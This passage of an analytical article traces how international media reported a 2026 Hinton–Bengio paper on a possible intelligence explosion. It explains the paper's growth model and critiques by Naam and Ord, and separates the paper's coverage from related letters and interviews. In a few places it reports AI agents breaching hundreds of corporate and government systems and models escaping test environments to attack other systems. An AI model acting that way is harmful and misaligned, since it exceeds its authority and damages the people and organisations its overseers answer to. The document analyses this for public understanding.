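The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times faster, although the paper warns that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. Ord notes that λ is at most one in the economic theory behind such models. This is less of a problem than it might seem, because historical data give better estimates of the ratio of λ to β than of either number. When growth is steady, software quality grows r times as fast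 as research labour, whatever the separate values of λ and β. If λ were one and the ratio were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

| Source | Wording, translated where necessary | Conditions given |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A year's worth of progress "would take about five weeks" | Full automation, stable returns, no other bottlenecks, about 1.5 years |
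| Olson | A year's worth of advances could occur "in a matter of weeks" | "In one scenario" |
| DeepTech深科技, headline | A year of AI progress may shrink to five weeks | None |
| 梦瑶 | A year of today's AI progress may need only about five weeks | "In extreme cases" |
| 董, headline | A year of today's AI progress may need only five weeks | None |
| 董, summary | Progress that takes a year today will need only five weeks | Full automation |
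| 董, body | The pace of AI progress may rise tenfold in about 1.5 years | Full automation, similar returns |

"In extreme cases" is misleading, because the authors used average values, not the highest ones. Readers can at least tell from the phrase that the figure depends on a lot going right. 董 also uses it, in a bolded sentence, and probably took it from 梦瑶 along with the other borrowed remarks. Later, 董 gives the range of 1.2 to 1.9 and explains the tenfold speed-up properly, so readers who get that far can see that the figure follows from the middle of the estimates.

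董's summary omits "may" and the year and a half of acceleration, so the pace of a year's progress in five weeks seems to begin as soon as AI takes over the research.

Olson's is the best short version. Olson writes "in one scenario", which makes clear that there are others, and "a matter of weeks", which doesn't imply that anyone can predict the pace to the nearest week. DeepTech's headline keeps "may" but adds that the explosion is "closer than imagined". The calculation doesn't support that addition, because it concerns only how fast AI would improve after full automation.

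### From "could" to "will"

The paper's title is a question, and according to its abstract, preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion "could" happen. Olson reports the authors as saying that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" one. Several paragraphs later, under the label "Reality check", Olson writes that the authors consider an explosion "far from certain" and includes all four obstacles the paper lists.

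These statements are hard to reconcile. "Will create" might mean that an explosion is certain once AI can do all the research, and that the only doubt is whether AI will get that far. But Chan and colleagues think even full automation might not be enough, because other obstacles would remain. Olson's later paragraph is the accurate one, and anyone who stopped reading before it would come away with a much stronger claim than the paper makes.

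Stan keeps "could trigger" even in the one-sentence description for search engines. Jucan's Romanian headline describes the godfathers as worried that the technology "will" see an explosion. 梦瑶 writes that humanity may already be on the eve of one, and 董 writes that one could come in the short term. The paper's conclusion that automation "might soon" trigger an explosion gives some support to this urgency.

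정 mostly keeps "could" as well but, like the Greek article on enikos.gr, does not mention the obstacles. Their readers learn that the outcome is uncertain but not why, so they cannot judge whether the doubts are serious or merely polite. 梦瑶 and 董 do explain the obstacles.

Olson, 정 and enikos.gr do not quote anyone who doubts the argument. All the doubts in their articles come from the paper's authors, who believe an explosion is likely enough to justify urgent preparation. An outside critic might have given the same doubts more weight or raised others. At least two critiques were already available when the paper appeared, and its notes cite one of them, Ord's.

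### Ramez Naam: the loop is too weak

On 27 September, the day before the paper came out, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published a long sceptical essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, on Noahpinion, Noah Smith's blog. Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he calculates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

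*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) defines such a loop as self-sustaining if growth keeps speeding up as technology improves, even with human labour and other outside inputs held fixed. This requires a 1 per cent improvement in the technology to raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms fall short of this unless another feedback loop adds to the effect.

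The numbers behind the five-week figure show how much difference such a loop could make. If the number of human researchers is fixed, a 1 per cent improvement in software changes the rate of new improvements by 1 − β, or −0.01 per cent. If AI does all the research, better software also enlarges the workforce, which adds λ and brings the total to 1.39 per cent. Research in 2026 was somewhere between these cases. Naam and the paper's authors therefore agree that the loop is not yet strong enough, but they disagree about how much full automation would strengthen it.

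In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's reasons. Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short stretches of the research process. He also argues that returns diminish, so each gain in capability adds less speed, and faster progress requires exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. In a later post he argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, which directly challenges the idea of a workforce of millions.

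Later evidence did the most damage to his claim about acceleration. On 5 November METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. Salvaggio writes that METR estimated the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, a doubling of the pace is much less than the tenfold speed-up in the paper.

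The absence of visible acceleration may have been weak evidence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop that becomes self-amplifying when research gains more from better AI than it loses to the growing difficulty of the problems. If *R* is the ratio of that gain to that loss, the threshold is *R* = 1. The delay τ between an improvement and its effect on further research does not change the threshold, but it limits the growth rate of small gains to at most ln(*R*)/τ, so doubling the delay halves the maximum rate. A loop could therefore already be above the threshold while progress still looked steady.

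Naam's argument about diminishing returns had better support. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that AI progress was accelerating, but that each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to the sceptics by comparing AI research to mathematics. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel argues that the two fields are similar because a computer can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. The comparison works well for small experiments but less well for ideas that researchers can test only at full scale, where each attempt may take months and a large share of a company's computers.

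In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) predicts superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with the sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. Naam is equally open to being wrong, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Smith is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen and doubts that the question matters much in practice, because he expects AI to surpass people in most respects without one.

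### Toby Ord: the loop takes time

Ord's analysis, published in August, is about the most extreme kind of growth, in which AI capability would become infinite on a particular date. Many models of recursive self-improvement, including the one behind the five-week figure, predict this once the feedback is strong enough. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 19 months. That is only two months after the point at which a year's progress would take five weeks.

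Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models that predict infinite progress break down before they reach it. The most quoted number in the Chinese coverage comes from a part of the curve very close to that breakdown, where there is least reason to trust the model.

Ord objects that these models treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps. Someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

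The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers now run twice as fast too, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of the fourth year. But if each generation takes at least one month, no more than 48 can fit into four years, and capability stays finite no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

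Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall towards zero. Developers can change the software around a model in seconds, but that alone will not produce unlimited improvement. Training a better model takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate before eventually levelling off.

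The time it takes to train each new model also makes the five-week figure harder to reach. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double about every two weeks. If a training run still took three months, each new model would have to be about 100 times better than the last.

The paper's definition of an intelligence explosion does not require infinite growth, so none of this rules one out. Ord makes the same point, using the same multiple as the paper. If self-improvement only made AI research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, people would still face a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

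Ord also warns against reading too much into early measurements. If an AI system's capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth could keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, though many people would conclude that a runaway explosion had begun. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

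## Other stories of autumn 2026 that resemble coverage of the paper

On 19 October, the news site Harvard Gazette published *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), an interview with the computer scientist Stephen Casper about *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026). Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center, which studies international security, had published that study on 15 October. Someone who had heard about the Hinton–Bengio paper three weeks before the interview could easily mistake it for coverage of that paper, because it discusses new research on AI catastrophes and has a line under its headline saying that companies "must act now". Casper did not sign the Hinton–Bengio paper.

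In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. Casper and colleagues examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major biological, chemical or cyber attack by terrorists using AI. Casper told the Gazette that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group chose these thresholds because some laws on advanced AI use similar ones. The study ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

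Casper expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight one. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A company that keeps them private can watch for misuse and block users, but anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards.

The Hinton–Bengio paper mentions such attacks too, but as dangers that faster AI progress could bring sooner.

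Pazzanese's introduction makes the interview easier to mistake for coverage of the Hinton–Bengio paper. It opens with the danger of AI "running amok" and recounts how agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. Those agents acted on their own, whereas the study is about people who use AI to do harm, and Casper said recent events had not motivated it. The introduction also mentions the calls for a slowdown, OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's warning to investors. It does not mention the paper, and neither does Casper when explaining why the group wrote the study. On this evidence, the interview does not count as coverage of the paper.

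The Gazette ran two other interviews that month in its series *Confronting AI*. Isaac Kohane cautioned against both doomer and utopian visions of AI, and Michael Brenner argued for the value of human guidance. The paper does not appear in the title or summary of either interview, although Brenner's title, "I don't know if this is going to turn out well", sounds like another warning about AI.

Copies of the Gazette's story added to the confusion. The Good Men Project, an American online magazine, reposted the interview on 27 October, making it look new. A short article on newsroomamerica.com, *Kennedy School 'Pre-Mortem' Warns Firms Must Act Now on AI-Enabled Terror Risk* (2026), dates the study to 20 October, five days late. It also reports that a Kennedy School "roundup" included an argument about the Supreme Court and a lecture about mistakes by universities, so the writer, or a program,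 had probably summarised a Harvard newsletter. The article names none of the study's authors, so readers would struggle to distinguish this warning from others.

### Why the stories ran together

Hinton and Bengio signed the paper on 28 September and an open letter on AI security on 13 October. Hinton also briefed members of the US Congress before the paper came out and gave several interviews after it. Headline writers called him a "godfather" or "pioneer" throughout, so a headline that mentioned only a "godfather" and a danger could have been about any of these events.

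The Hugging Face breach appears in the paper, and journalists brought it up again when they reported on Hinton's interviews. Independent oversight and incident reporting are among the proposals in both the letter and the paper.

*The Guardian* reported on the paper in September, then published interviews with Hinton on 13 October and 3 November. A foreign site that credits *The Guardian* for a warning by Hinton could therefore be drawing on any of these three pieces.

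### The letter of 400 scientists

On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee advanced AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. The signatories wanted developers to initially isolate new models from outside networks and put them under independent oversight.

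They argued that voluntary promises were not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. But Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

The letter mainly addresses things that had already happened, such as models getting out of badly secured test environments and attacking other systems, while the paper's central argument is a forecast about the speed of progress. LeCun, who blames the incidents on bad engineering, did not sign the letter. But his view is compatible with much of what it proposes, since badly built test environments are a good reason to have common standards for them.

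The letter's registry would also cover only incidents, not the share of research done by AI, which Chan and colleagues want companies to report.

Many headlines hid these differences by focusing on the two most famous signatories. On the Canadian technology site BetaKit, Nichols (2026) used the headline *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, which starts with the two names in Stan's headline about the paper. The Pakistani newspaper The News International used nearly the same wording and called them "AI pioneers". "Join 400 scientists" also suggests that Hinton and Bengio added their names to an existing group of 400, whereas Reuters counts them among the 400.

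The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) is harder to mistake for coverage of the paper, because its headline is about hacking and its summary mentions dozens of Canadian academics among the signatories.

Two Greek sites covered the letter. HuffPost Greece reported in its headline that 400 scientists want a supervisory body. Its article is probably secondhand, since the summary mentions the containment standards and the list of incidents in the same order as Reuters, and the photograph's file name begins with "reuters". A day later, Amprazis (2026) wrote in *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες*, for Techmaniacs, that the scientists wanted an international "brake" on powerful AI. The word has some basis, because isolating and checking a new model could delay its release, but it fits the paper better. Chan and colleagues propose ways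 to slow or pause research, and Reuters mentions no such request in the letter.

### Hinton's answer to Jensen Huang

*The Guardian*'s October interview with Hinton, by Leyland Cecco in Toronto, appeared on the same day as the letter. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, an article for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) reports that Hinton used the interview to answer Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In September Huang had told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

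Huang's podcast came out on 23 September, five days before the paper, so his remark was not a reply to it, though it is easy to mistake for one. He was attacking Hinton's own estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades, which he called "not grounded on science".

Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison is a good argument for caution if the estimate is roughly right, but it does not answer Huang's complaint about where the number came from. Hinton also said that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue AI agents talking to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened", which shows that one prediction came true.

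Headlines about this interview emphasized different parts of it. *The Guardian*'s, as a contributor called reinheitsgebot copied it to the discussion site Drudge Retort, was about "alien beings" and choosing humans over them. The American news site Common Dreams focused on Hinton calling President Trump a "corrupt, senile felon". Constantin's title for shared links was about Huang.

Hinton also gave warnings unrelated to the letter or to Huang. In IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), published on 21 October, the remedy was to design advanced systems that put human welfare first. That is a request to AI developers, while the paper's recommendations are mostly for governments.

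### One blackout, several headlines

*The Guardian* published its next interview with Hinton on 3 November. According to the summary of Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, people might turn out to have been better off never developing AI, and AI could cause a large-scale incident "this year or next", such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Three weeks earlier, Hinton had told the newspaper that he was not predicting anything specific.

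| Outlet | Date | Headline in translation | Point it emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | 3 November | AI "godfather" Geoffrey Hinton: it might turn out we were better off without AI | Regret |
| B.T., Danish | 4 November | AI godfather sounds the alarm: "We will see Chernobyl" | A disaster |
| iefimerida, Greek | 4 November | "Perhaps humanity would have been better off without artificial intelligence after all": the "godfather" of AI warns | Regret |
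| Huxiu, on Sina, Chinese | 6 November | The "AI godfather's" latest warning: AI may tear all of society apart | Social division |
| Futurism, American | 7 November | AI godfather says to get ready for a Chernobyl-style "blackout" caused by AI | A disaster |

The headline and summary of iefimerida's article (Arseniou, 2026) leave out the blackout, whereas Madsen (2026), in *AI-godfather slår alarm*, invites Danish readers to imagine that the electricity suddenly goes off. Huxiu, which credits *The Guardian* by name, uses a third theme in its headline. All three articles go back to the same interview, but readers in Greece, Denmark and China could come away with different ideas of what Hinton had warned about.

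The forecast also grew firmer. In *The Guardian*'s summary, AI "could" trigger an incident, but the Danish headline says "we will see" a Chernobyl, and *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) describes one as "only a matter of time". Hinton may have spoken more firmly in the interview than the summary suggests. The 14 months in the Hungarian headline on 444 probably come from "this year or next", since just under 14 months remained between the interview and the end of 2027. The conversion is correct but makes a loose estimate look exact.

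This forecast differs from the paper's argument in cause and scale. A temporary power cut requires only a system that can do serious damage, which might exist without any acceleration in AI research. A power cut also would not mean that an intelligence explosion had begun.

Hinton reused phrases, so a translated article containing one of them could come from more than one interview. Kennedy's piece for Channel 4 News on 20 November, for example, has both "Chernobyl", which Hinton had used in early November, and "alien beings", which he had used in October. Neither phrase suggests that an article is about the paper.

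### The visit to Congress

Hinton's visit to Congress was the closest of these stories to the paper's subject. On 16 September, 12 days before the paper came out, he spoke at a closed meeting at the US Capitol. HuffPost Greece covered the meeting six days later and reported in its headline that the "godfather of AI" thought there was "one year perhaps" left to set limits.

According to a summary above the article, Hinton emphasised the threat of recursive self-improvement because it could let AI escape human control. The summary also says that he proposed a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced AI models, and that Senator Rand Paul objected that this could harm innovation. According to a note, the summary was produced by AI and may contain errors. It changes at least one detail, giving the headline's "one year perhaps" as one year.

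Chan and colleagues give no deadline for governments to act, although a reader who came across this article in October could easily have connected it with the closing window in their paper. Hinton gave several time estimates, none of them for the start of an intelligence explosion: perhaps a year for Congress to set limits, "a couple of years" for people to adapt to the "alien beings", and this year or next for a large-scale incident.

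### How to tell them apart

| Date | Document or event | Who spoke | Main danger | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Closed meeting at the Capitol | Hinton | Self-improving AI that escapes control | A law on shutdown mechanisms |
| 28 September | Hinton–Bengio paper | 22 authors | Rapid acceleration through automated AI research | Reporting by companies, ways to slow or pause research, preparation |
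| 13 October | Open letter | About 400 scientists | AI systems that break out and hack others | An international body, containment standards and a registry |
| 13 October | *Guardian* interview | Hinton | AI taking over | More than self-regulation by the industry |
| 15 October | Belfer Center study | Casper and colleagues | Terrorists using AI | Decisive action by AI companies |
| 3 November | *Guardian* interview | Hinton | A temporary blackout of power or finance | No specific measure in the newspaper's summary |

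The number of authors is the quickest check. An article that mentions 22 researchers, or "more than 20", is probably about the paper, and one that mentions 400 is about the letter. But some headlines mention only Hinton, and an article may leave out his co-authors.

An article's date can mislead, because the Chinese reports of the paper came out in October and other sites reposted old articles as new. The date of the document or event being reported is more useful. For instance, Hinton's meeting at the Capitol cannot have been about the paper's publication, even if someone translated a report of the meeting in October.

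The best way to tell if an article is about the paper is to check whether it explains that AI is taking over the work of making better AI. This rules out coverage of the letter, the Belfer study and the blackout forecast, but not of the visit to Congress. To rule that out, a reader also needs the date or the co-authors.

An article can pass these tests and still contain more than one story. Constantin's article covers both the *Guardian* interview and the letter, but keeps them apart by explaining that they came out on the same day. Its description for shared links, however, says in one sentence that Hinton answers Huang and joins the 400 scientists, so someone who saw only the link might think that signing the letter was part of the answer.

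The Croatian article in *Jutarnji list* may also combine Hinton's BBC interview with the paper. If so, readers could easily attribute Hinton's estimate of extinction risk to his co-authors as well.
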